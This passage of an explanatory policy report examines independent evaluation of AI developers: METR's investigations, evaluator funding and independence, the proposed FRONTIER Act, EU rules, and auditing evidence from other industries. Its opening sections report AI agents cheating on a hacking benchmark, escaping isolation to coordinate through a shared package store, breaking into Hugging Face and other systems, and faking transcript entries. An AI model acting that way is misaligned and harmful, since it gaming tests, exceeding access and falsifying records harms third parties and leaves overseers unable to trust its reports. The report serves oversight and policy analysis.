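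The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Its designers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. Agents stuck with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

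Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flags they were supposed to capture. But they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject improperly obtained flags, so they hoped to learn how it worked from records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day it found that a malicious dataset could make the site's server release unrelated data, and another agent then ran its own code on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents joined the attack.

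The team also found that roughly 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but had run another. The fakes it found were small experiments, but the models had begun to tamper with what evaluators normally treat as the record of what happened.

OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions, one of which it had added, and to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded the unauthorised message boards that agents had been using since May, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the company's safeguards and its planned fixes. The investigators couldn't run the model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. They had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, to analyse it. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators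 couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

The investigators were supposed to visit only once, and OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and provided a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. To check for further gaps, the investigators took 100 random messages from the message board and tried to find the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity.

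OpenAI had agreed in advance that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of the work, but it could remove any other non-public information. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. OpenAI also cut some details of how the main model was trained. The investigators wrote that, apart from the cuts marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

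OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response. In a footnote, they acknowledge that they were aware their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. The same pressure might lead a paid firm to soften a report, and METR felt it even though it earned no fee. METR did better than most evaluators covered here by disclosing this pressure to readers.

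### The reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed several of the reports Anthropic publishes on the risks from its models. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of models automating AI research. Anthropic planned changes in response, and METR updated its review to reflect them. Unlike most evaluators, METR published both versions with an account of the differences, so readers can see how Anthropic's response changed the review.

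The October 2026 review was harsher. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, considered Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

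Anthropic could have vetoed this review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments. This is good evidence that METR will publish severe criticism and that Anthropic will sometimes let it. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if METR decided the risk was high, since a company can more easily tolerate criticism of its reasoning from a reviewer who agrees with its conclusion. When a company has a veto, the public also sees only the reviews that the company chooses not to block.

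Jurkovic and colleagues had read only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and described their review as relatively lightweight. METR has since gained much deeper access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), the team has six members, with company hardware and office space, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

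Anthropic kept the right to redact and used it heavily in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR added a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

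A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning. Readers have to take much of this on trust, because in November METR had seen a great deal but could show them only a small part of it. In October it had seen little, and Anthropic had redacted nothing. Deeper access probably improved METR's judgement but also made it harder for others to check.

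### The effect of refusing payment

METR has no fee or repeat contract to lose if it criticises a developer, and no defences or software to sell the developer. These are advantages over a commercial firm. But METR still needs developers' consent for access, and it couldn't have done most of its work in 2026 without that access.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges replies that METR has too few staff, is not meaningfully independent, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI companies' employees, and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant would generally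 have a conflict of interest after living with or dating the people under audit.

The point about authority is hard to answer, because a bank can't send its supervisor away. But Gyges goes too far in suggesting that METR's presence achieves nothing. The October review came out a month later. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) also acknowledges that the company came across its fourth break-in while assembling transcripts for METR, so even an outsider with no power to punish a company can make it examine its own records more closely.

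**Free credits.** The Hugging Face investigators used about $400,000 worth of free model access in six days. OpenAI counts subsidised use of its models as compensation, so by that definition METR was compensated. METR could have paid this sum, which is less than 1% of the $71 million it had just raised. OpenAI also granted favours that METR could not have bought so easily, because only the company under investigation could provide them. These included a tenfold increase in how fast METR could use the model and a version without the filters that block hacking-related work.

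METR's list of supporters is fairly long but gives no amounts, so outsiders can't tell from it whether a few donors provide most of the money. One supporter, the AI Security Institute, is also an evaluator. It had its own containment failure in July, and METR would have a conflict of interest if asked to investigate that failure. Donors who give because they fear losing control of AI might prefer alarming results. METR's repeated finding that current risks were low is some evidence that it doesn't simply give them such results.

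METR needs people who understand the newest models, and many of them could work for a developer, so it advertises base salaries competitive with those of the top AI companies. When developers raise their pay, METR has to either lose recruits or raise more money, which makes it more dependent on large donors. People also move between developers and METR, whose founder came from OpenAI. An employee who hopes to join a developer later has a reason to stay on good terms with it. There is no public evidence that this has changed a METR finding.

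Nonprofit evaluators can have security failures too. METR (2026) disclosed in August that in March attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models. In May they had tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information. After the Irregular breaches, it also made an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence that its agents had hacked third parties.

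### Producing evidence and judging it

METR runs tests and also judges the arguments that developers base on tests. Buck argues that these are very different jobs and that one organisation needn't do both. A hacking test or an attack on a company's monitoring software produces facts, while a review of a developer's risk report analyses what all the available facts imply. Buck finds it strange that papers such as *Frontier AI Auditing* so often treat the two together.

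Testing a developer's systems and making an overall risk assessment seem to need different skills, which is one reason to separate them. Another is that the company will probably supply all but a small share of the facts in a serious risk assessment, so the person weighing the whole case works several steps away from any single test. Buck sees little benefit in having the people who try to break into a developer's systems work for the organisation that makes the overall assessment.

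Separating measurement from judgment would help with firms like Irregular. A developer could pay Irregular to measure a model's hacking ability, while a separate body that took no money from developers decided whether the result supported a release. Payment from developers does more harm when the evaluator is giving an opinion than when it is taking a measurement that others can repeat, although Irregular's measurements are difficult to repeat because its challenges are private.

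But a judge who never gathers evidence depends on what the developer knows and chooses to supply. A reviewer who had accepted Anthropic's count of its break-ins in July would have missed one of the four. The Hugging Face team found the gaps in OpenAI's first set of transcripts because it was working with the raw data. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitors, and that work fed into the Frontier Risk Report, which Buck counts as both gathering evidence and judging it. The argument supports letting organisations specialise more than it supports forbidding them to do both.

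Assessors also face problems that have little to do with who pays them. Buck uses the term "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as an insult, for reports whose conclusions rest on private facts that they don't state. METR's November assessment is a clear example. Assessors also have to decide how to treat developers that withhold information. Making a best guess rewards companies for hiding bad news, while assuming the worst makes the ratings less credible to people who know more. AI Lab Watch once marked Google down on security for disclosing little, and some Google DeepMind staff said this made the ratings less credible or less useful.

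## Laws and bills on who may evaluate AI developers

METR can review a developer's safety work only if the developer agrees. In 2026, members of the US Congress proposed making outside review compulsory for the largest developers and licensing some of the reviewers. By early December there was no public sign that either chamber had voted on these proposals. The rules in force in California and the European Union require much less of evaluators.

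### Two texts in Congress

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The draft was 269 pages long, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, and also covered subjects such as job training and fraud. On 23 July, Obernolte introduced a shorter bill drawn from it, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), with Trahan among the cosponsors.

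The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) has three sponsors from each party and was still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Later that month, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

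Both texts rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that the government would license to assess developers. In the June draft, an IVO would check whether a developer had followed the rules and judge whether its safety measures were good enough. The FRONTIER Act splits these jobs between an outside compliance auditor and an IVO.

### The compliance auditor and the IVO

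The difference matters because developers write their own safety frameworks. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to add extra safeguards if a model solves half of a set of hard hacking challenges. The compliance auditor would check that the developer ran the challenges and, if the model solved half of them, added the safeguards. The developer could pass this audit even if the threshold was far too high. The IVO would assess whether the threshold, the challenges and the safeguards were adequate.

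The compliance audit is a little stronger than this suggests, because the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for every framework. But those requirements would be general, and only the IVO would judge how well a framework suited a particular developer.

The FRONTIER Act also defines "adequate". A developer's precautions must ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking the probability and size of both into account. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve certain kinds of behaviour by the model, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

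This test could be lenient towards very useful models. A 1% chance each year of a $10 billion accident has an expected cost of $100 million a year. A model worth $1 billion a year to its users would pass easily if the IVO compared only those two figures, though many people would find a 1% chance of such an accident unacceptable. IVOs would also have to estimate economic benefits, an odd task for security specialists.

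| | June draft: IVO | FRONTIER Act: compliance auditor | FRONTIER Act: IVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants the licence | director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | no licence needed | under secretary of commerce for AI security |
| Which developers must hire one | over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
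| How often it reports | every six months | every year | at least every six months |
| Who chooses it | the developer | the developer | the developer |
| Rule on pay | none specific | developer may pay, but not according to results | none specific |
| Conflicts of interest | left to regulations | neither side may have a financial interest in the other | left to regulations |
| Cooling-off period for staff | none | none | none |
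| Publication of its report | not required | summary and redacted copy | summary and redacted copy |
| Immunity from lawsuits | broad | none | broad |

All three columns apply only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

### How independent an IVO would have to be

Under both texts, an applicant must have "demonstrated its independence from the artificial intelligence industry" before it can get a licence, but neither text defines independence. If developers pay for their assessments, every IVO will earn money from the industry, so officials would have to decide how much of this income to allow. They would also have to decide whether an IVO could sell advice or software to a company it assesses. The regulations must at least require IVOs to report their funding and check their own staff and leadership for conflicts of interest.

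The FRONTIER Act explicitly bans pay that depends on results only for the compliance auditor, although the IVO makes the more difficult and consequential judgement. The Commerce Department could extend the ban to IVOs by regulation and add the cooling-off period that Brundage and colleagues recommended for people who move between developers and auditors. But a later administration could weaken these rules without going back to Congress.

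Neither text prevents a developer from replacing a strict IVO with a more lenient one. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this by letting the under secretary order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. Congress's Government Accountability Office would also report each year on the number of IVOs and threats to their independence.

An IVO could demand unredacted records, access to systems and interviews with staff, which is far more access than most evaluators get now. The developer could impose narrowly tailored confidentiality and security rules, but the IVO would have to report any serious limits on its work. The compliance auditor would have similar access rights, but the developer could require it to work on the premises and restrict its note-taking.

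### Reports, lost licences and lawsuits

The FRONTIER Act requires an IVO to send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, which makes it harder for the developer to get a finding softened before the government sees it. The developer then has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the IVO has another seven days to give its opinion of the plan.

Developers must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. They may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger security, but must describe and justify what they removed. The under secretary, the US attorney general and participating state attorneys general could have a redaction reviewed, but outside readers would have to rely on one of these officials to request it. METR had no access to such a review when Anthropic cut most of the informative evidence from its November assessment.

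If an IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model. Under the June draft, the IVO would have had seven days to alert the attorney general instead.

Both texts require officials to revoke an IVO's licence if it loses its independence, neglects its duties or misleads officials about its methods. An IVO would also lose its licence if its methods became obsolete. This is a real possibility in cyber testing, where Irregular's challenges went from difficult to nearly solved in about a year.

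Another ground for revocation is that models an IVO verified turn out not to be safe enough. The June draft had no exception, so an IVO might have faced revocation because its client ignored its advice. The FRONTIER Act protects an IVO that identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

**Immunity.** Nobody could sue a licensed IVO over losses from a catastrophic risk of a model it had assessed, except for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. The victim would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that had followed the regulations would have a complete defence.

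This protection is very wide. A company that lost $2 billion in an AI-driven attack could not sue the IVO even if it had knowingly falsified its report. Both texts forbid such falsification, but their fines apply to developers, so the main penalty for the IVO would be losing its licence. (Other laws against deceiving the government might still apply.)

There is a reasonable case for some immunity, because a firm earning a few million dollars from an assessment could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster, and the developer would remain liable. But Brundage and colleagues wanted such protection for good-faith work, which wouldn't include an IVO's lies.

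### Arguments over the bills

Obernolte argues that the FRONTIER Act would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers clear rules. Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, emphasises that it applies to only a handful of companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

Industry objections to audit requirements usually concern cost and staff time. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House has also been sceptical of strict requirements on companies. The fees would be small for the largest developers. Brundage and colleagues estimate that their more thorough audits would cost several million dollars a year. The smallest developer that needed an IVO would spend an average of $3.3 billion a year on AI, and a $5 million assessment would add about 0.15%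 to that.

The compliance audit could be a heavier burden for a young company. One that only just met the revenue threshold would have revenue of about $17 million a year, and a $600,000 audit would take 3.6% of that. But it would also be spending over $300 million a year on AI, so it could hardly call the audit unaffordable. The demands on staff may be a better objection, since the largest developers would have to handle an annual audit, two IVO reports a year and quarterly summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

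From the other side, a safety group complained that the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but thinks oversight would begin too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time. Anthropic's experience supports the point about records, since it found its January break-in only in August and could do so because it had kept the transcripts.

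Another problem with the FRONTIER Act's timing is that the deadline for using an IVO depends on when one is licensed. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write its licensing rules. The largest existing developers would then have until a year after the first licence was granted to an IVO with room for clients. If Congress passed the bill on 1 January 2027, they might not need an IVO until the second half of 2028, or ever if nobody qualified. The June draft set a deadline of one year from enactment, but its audit rules would expire after three years, leaving at most two years of compulsory audits.

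**State laws.** The June draft and the FRONTIER Act would both stop states from passing many rules of their own. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for advanced AI, but said it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. The draft's three-year ban covered any state law that specifically regulated the development of AI models. The FRONTIER Act's ban is limited to certain subjects, including outside audits and incident reports, but has no expiry date.

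As worded, the newer ban applies to state laws that put new obligations on developers, so a state might still be able to regulate evaluators directly, for example by requiring them to check that a test environment is sealed. The sponsors may not have intended this, and a court might read the ban differently.

### Anthropic's draft and the case against licences

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, but wouldn't need a licence, and would periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to report it within 72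 hours of completing its assessment.

Registration gives the government a list of evaluators, while licensing also lets it reject those that lack skill or independence before they start work. The best argument for registration is speed, since few organisations can do this work, and METR or Apollo Research could register immediately instead of waiting for the government to write rules and approve their methods. A strict licensing system might also favour large audit firms that are good at paperwork but know little about AI.

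Still, requiring evaluators to register while their clients continue to pay them would leave the market much as it is. Anthropic has an interest in that outcome because it chooses and hosts its own evaluators. There is no evidence that it wrote the rule to protect a lenient evaluator.

Critics focused on another part of the draft, which limited when the government could block a model. Officials would have to show a court that the model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this provision was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today.

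The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures for deaths, injuries and damage. The main difference is that the secretary of commerce could order a suspension first, and the developer would have to challenge it afterwards. An evaluator's warning is more useful if officials can act on it within days.

Anthropic defended the leaked draft as "sensible policies" that it had advocated since June. Quartz (2026) reported in June that Anthropic wanted mandatory independent testing and rules for four kinds of catastrophic risk, including AI that speeds up AI development. According to Politico, the draft let the government block a model over only three of these, leaving out AI-accelerated development.

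Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the text didn't include everything the company wanted in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepted that companies don't circulate their ideal bill, but worried that this one would become the starting point for negotiations. His concern is fair, since legislators who lack expertise may well start with whatever text they have. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic also promised to rewrite the wording on state laws, calling it "not precise enough".

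### California, Illinois and the EU code

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish details of how they prevent risks to public safety (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan*, 2025). They must explain how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and, when they release a model, disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. But SB 53 doesn't require them to hire an evaluator, and it sets no qualifications for one. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill before it passed, though it would have preferred a federal law.

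It is less clear whether Illinois has enacted SB 315, which the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) grouped in June 2026 with SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as "recent and pending" state laws. The institute was describing an OpenAI proposal to copy these measures into federal law and then stop states from regulating separately. The FRONTIER Act might prevent Illinois from enforcing any new audit duties that SB 315 placed on developers.

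The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring outside evaluation. It is voluntary, but a developer can follow it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models, in addition to their own tests. The code has two main exceptions:

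- **A similar model:** the developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process.
- **No suitable evaluator:** the developer can go ahead if it searched early and found nobody qualified, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

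The second exception is understandable in such a small field, but it also lets a developer benefit from a shortage of evaluators. The code does not require evaluators to hold a licence. They must have expertise, experience and good information security, and promise to protect confidential information. An evaluator could meet all of these requirements and still run a test that endangers other people's computers.

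### Irregular's faulty tests under these rules

Irregular would not have needed a licence for its tests under either congressional text, because licences are for organisations that carry out the official assessment of a developer, whereas Irregular supplied tests and results that the developers used in their own decisions. Both texts require a developer's framework to explain how it uses third parties to assess dangerous capabilities and safeguards, but they set no conditions for those third parties, such as sealing the test environment or warning other clients when something goes wrong.

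If a licensed IVO hired Irregular as a subcontractor, the FRONTIER Act would require the IVO to name Irregular in its licence application and describe its staff's qualifications. Irregular would have to follow the IVO's rules on conflicts of interest and confidentiality for that work, though it probably wouldn't need its own licence. The IVO would remain responsible for Irregular's mistakes and could lose its licence over them.

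The same test could therefore fall under strict rules or hardly any, depending on who ordered it. This makes sense if the rules are meant to ensure that official assessments are trustworthy, but little sense if they are meant to protect outsiders, because a model that escapes from a test does the same damage whoever ordered the test.

The developers might have had to report the breaches under the FRONTIER Act, which gives a developer 72 hours to tell the government once it reasonably believes that a "critical safety incident" has occurred. The relevant category of incident is loss of control of a model, which the bill doesn't define. A developer could argue that it never lost control, since the models were carrying out a hacking exercise it had ordered. The June draft allowed 15 days but had a broader category, the failure of a model's "risk-mitigation measures".

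If the breaches did count, Anthropic would have had to report its first three by about 27 July, three days before it went public. Google would probably have had to report by early August, assuming Irregular told it in late July. The government would have known about all four developers weeks before the public did. But the reports would be confidential, so the public would have learned of the incidents only from the companies, the press or an anonymised annual summary. The bill would allow, but not require, Irregular to report the breaches itself.

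SB 53 was already in force when the breaches happened. It also requires reports on a loss of control, but only if it causes death or bodily injury. That category didn't apply because the victims lost data or had their systems broken into.

All four developers would almost certainly be large enough to need an IVO. An IVO might have asked how Anthropic checked its contractors' work before giving them a powerful model. The breaches fell far short of a catastrophe, but they showed that models could attack real companies without anyone noticing for months. An IVO could reasonably have called that a serious weakness. A compliance auditor would have objected only if the developer had broken a promise in its framework, which might not have included one about contractors' test environments.

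**Lawsuits.** The immunity would not have covered Irregular, which had no licence and whose tests caused no catastrophe. The victims could still sue under ordinary law, for example for negligence, because both texts leave such laws in place.

The Commerce Department could fill some of these gaps by adding safe testing to the minimum requirements for frameworks. Until it or another regulator does so, the rules that best fit Irregular's mistake are those Anthropic now asks its evaluators to accept.

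### The European Commission's inquiries

European officials have taken an interest in the developers' break-ins, acting under a law that already applies. By mid-October 2026, the European Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, in a story that Reuters summarised, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

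The main legal question is whether the AI Act covers such tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before the developer puts it on the market, and some lawyers argue that this places the tests outside the Commission's authority. Many pre-release hacking tests fit the exemption, which is sensible because developers should be free to study a dangerous model before they decide whether to release it.

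But the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test was no longer confined to a laboratory once a model used a live internet connection to attack real companies. The developers could reply that they had planned a simulation and that an accident doesn't turn it into a real-world trial. That reply is stronger for Irregular's tests, where nobody meant the models to reach outside companies, than for a test with deliberate internet access.

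The Commission could also argue from the Act's requirement that developers of the most capable models assess and reduce serious risks. Its guidelines apply this duty throughout a model's life, including its development. If the guidelines are right, a developer that sells a model in Europe may have to answer for how it tested the model during development. The two readings are hard to reconcile, and a court may eventually have to choose between them.

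Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines apply to model providers, so the Commission could not use them against Irregular for building the tests.

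## Evidence from other industries and proposals to change who pays

The FRONTIER Act would leave AI developers to choose, and probably pay, their own IVOs. Factories, bond issuers and listed companies have long hired their own assessors. Economists have measured how this affects assessments in a few of these markets, and their findings range from slight leniency to widespread false reporting.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

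The best evidence comes from Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state. Since 1996, plants there that could cause serious pollution have had to submit an environmental audit every year. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

The system already had several safeguards that people now propose for AI auditors. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off any that filed false reports. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row. Even so, auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), far less than it cost to take the measurements.

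Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to use private auditors. A lottery put 233 of them under new rules for two years, while the other 240 kept the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- **Random assignment:** the researchers drew an auditor for each plant, and the plant had to accept it.
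- **Central payment:** auditors received a flat fee from a common pool, set high enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- **Back-checks:** staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Accuracy pay:** in the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

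Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. This allowed the researchers to compare reported and actual pollution in both groups:

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Average fee per audit | about 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Airborne particles: auditors' readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
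| Airborne particles: back-check readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported about 85% of all readings as legal, when the true figure was about 56%. They seem to have invented many of the results, choosing numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously good. The new rules cut false reports by about 80%, though auditors still reported too many particle readings just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it).

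Fifteen audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two sets and found that the firm reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. More honest firms joining the new system therefore can't explain the improvement.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than plants under the old ones, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because their wastewater was cleaner. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

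The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the worst polluters made nearly all the cuts. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% where it was less than 1.5 times. Accurate reports changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. Better-paid and more independent AI evaluators might likewise have little effect if nobody could delay a release because of their findings.

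### How much of the effect came from payment

The experiment can't show what would have happened if only the source of the money had changed. The new rules also changed who chose the auditor, nearly doubled the fee, and added checks and bonuses. The sample was too small to test each part separately.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win auditors work, even if they were paid from a pool. Without back-checks, auditors could keep the higher fee without doing the work properly, or pass some of it to the plant in return for an easier job. A randomly chosen auditor can't audit properly if the fee doesn't cover the measurements.

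There is some weaker evidence about individual parts of the new rules. When accuracy pay began, pollution readings by auditors under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to readings under the old rules. All of these auditors became eligible at once, so something else that happened then could have contributed. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old rules after the colleges had checked one of their clients in that group, which suggests that back-checks helped.

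This is good evidence for adopting all four reforms together in AI, but weak evidence for adopting only one. METR's refusal of fees, for example, resembles only the second reform, and developers still decide whether to give METR access.

### Bond ratings in the 1970s

A change in the bond market comes closer to isolating the effect of who pays. Rating agencies grade borrowers on how likely they are to repay their debts. Investors used to pay for the grades, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For about four years, the two agencies rated the same bonds under different payment systems.

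Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P began charging issuers, its ratings were lower on average than Moody's. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Because both agencies rated the same bonds, a general improvement in companies' finances wouldn't explain the rise.

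S&P gave more generous ratings only to bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) put the average increase at about a fifth of a rating category. This lowered the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars, which implies a bond of about $51 million.

The study's main weakness is that it compares one agency's opinion with another's. Higher ratings weren't necessarily less accurate, since S&P might have been too strict when investors were paying. But that wouldn't easily explain why S&P raised its ratings only for the bonds with larger conflicts of interest. The switch also gave issuers more bargaining power, so even this case doesn't fully separate the effect of who pays from the effect of who chooses the agency.

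Having users pay instead creates a different conflict. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors want those yields but have to hold more capital against bonds with poor ratings, so they, like issuers, benefit from generous ratings. If regulators relied on AI evaluations, companies that wanted permission to use a powerful model might similarly prefer a lenient evaluator.

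### What US law changed after Enron

The American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from the company. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, argue that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it didn't want to upset a valuable client.

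Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It put auditors of listed companies under a private nonprofit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which decides who may audit those companies, investigates auditors and fines them. The act also restricted the other services an auditor could sell to a company it audited. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, adopted further rules that restricted such work and required its disclosure.

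Congress still let companies pay their own auditors. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of making companies change auditors periodically, but the act didn't require it. Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives, and in every market they knew of in 2013, the audited party hired its auditor directly.

The rule on other services is the easiest to copy for AI evaluators, and Brundage and colleagues have proposed a similar one. It would remove one conflict of interest, but an evaluator would still want the developer to hire it again.

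### Evidence that reputation and liability help

Client-paid assessors don't always give in to their clients, and reputation is one likely reason. If a rating agency gave every paying client the top grade, its ratings would soon lose their value. Even in Gujarat, the researchers found some evidence in a companion study that auditors known for accuracy could charge more. S&P's increase was also small, and it didn't raise its ratings of bonds where its conflict of interest was weaker.

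The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, defends having issuers pay for ratings. It reports that higher-rated securities defaulted less often over ten years than lower-rated ones, even in the mortgage markets at the centre of the 2008–2009 financial crisis. This shows that the ratings contained useful information, but an agency can rank securities correctly and still grade them all too generously. An AI evaluator could likewise correctly identify the more dangerous of two models but wrongly judge both to be safe.

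Duflo and colleagues suggest that reputation works better in markets with few assessors, because each has more to lose, but that recent American experience shows reputation alone isn't enough without a regulator. Reputation also depends on outsiders eventually finding out who was right. Investors can see when a bond defaults, but an AI evaluation may go unchallenged for years because nobody else can run the test.

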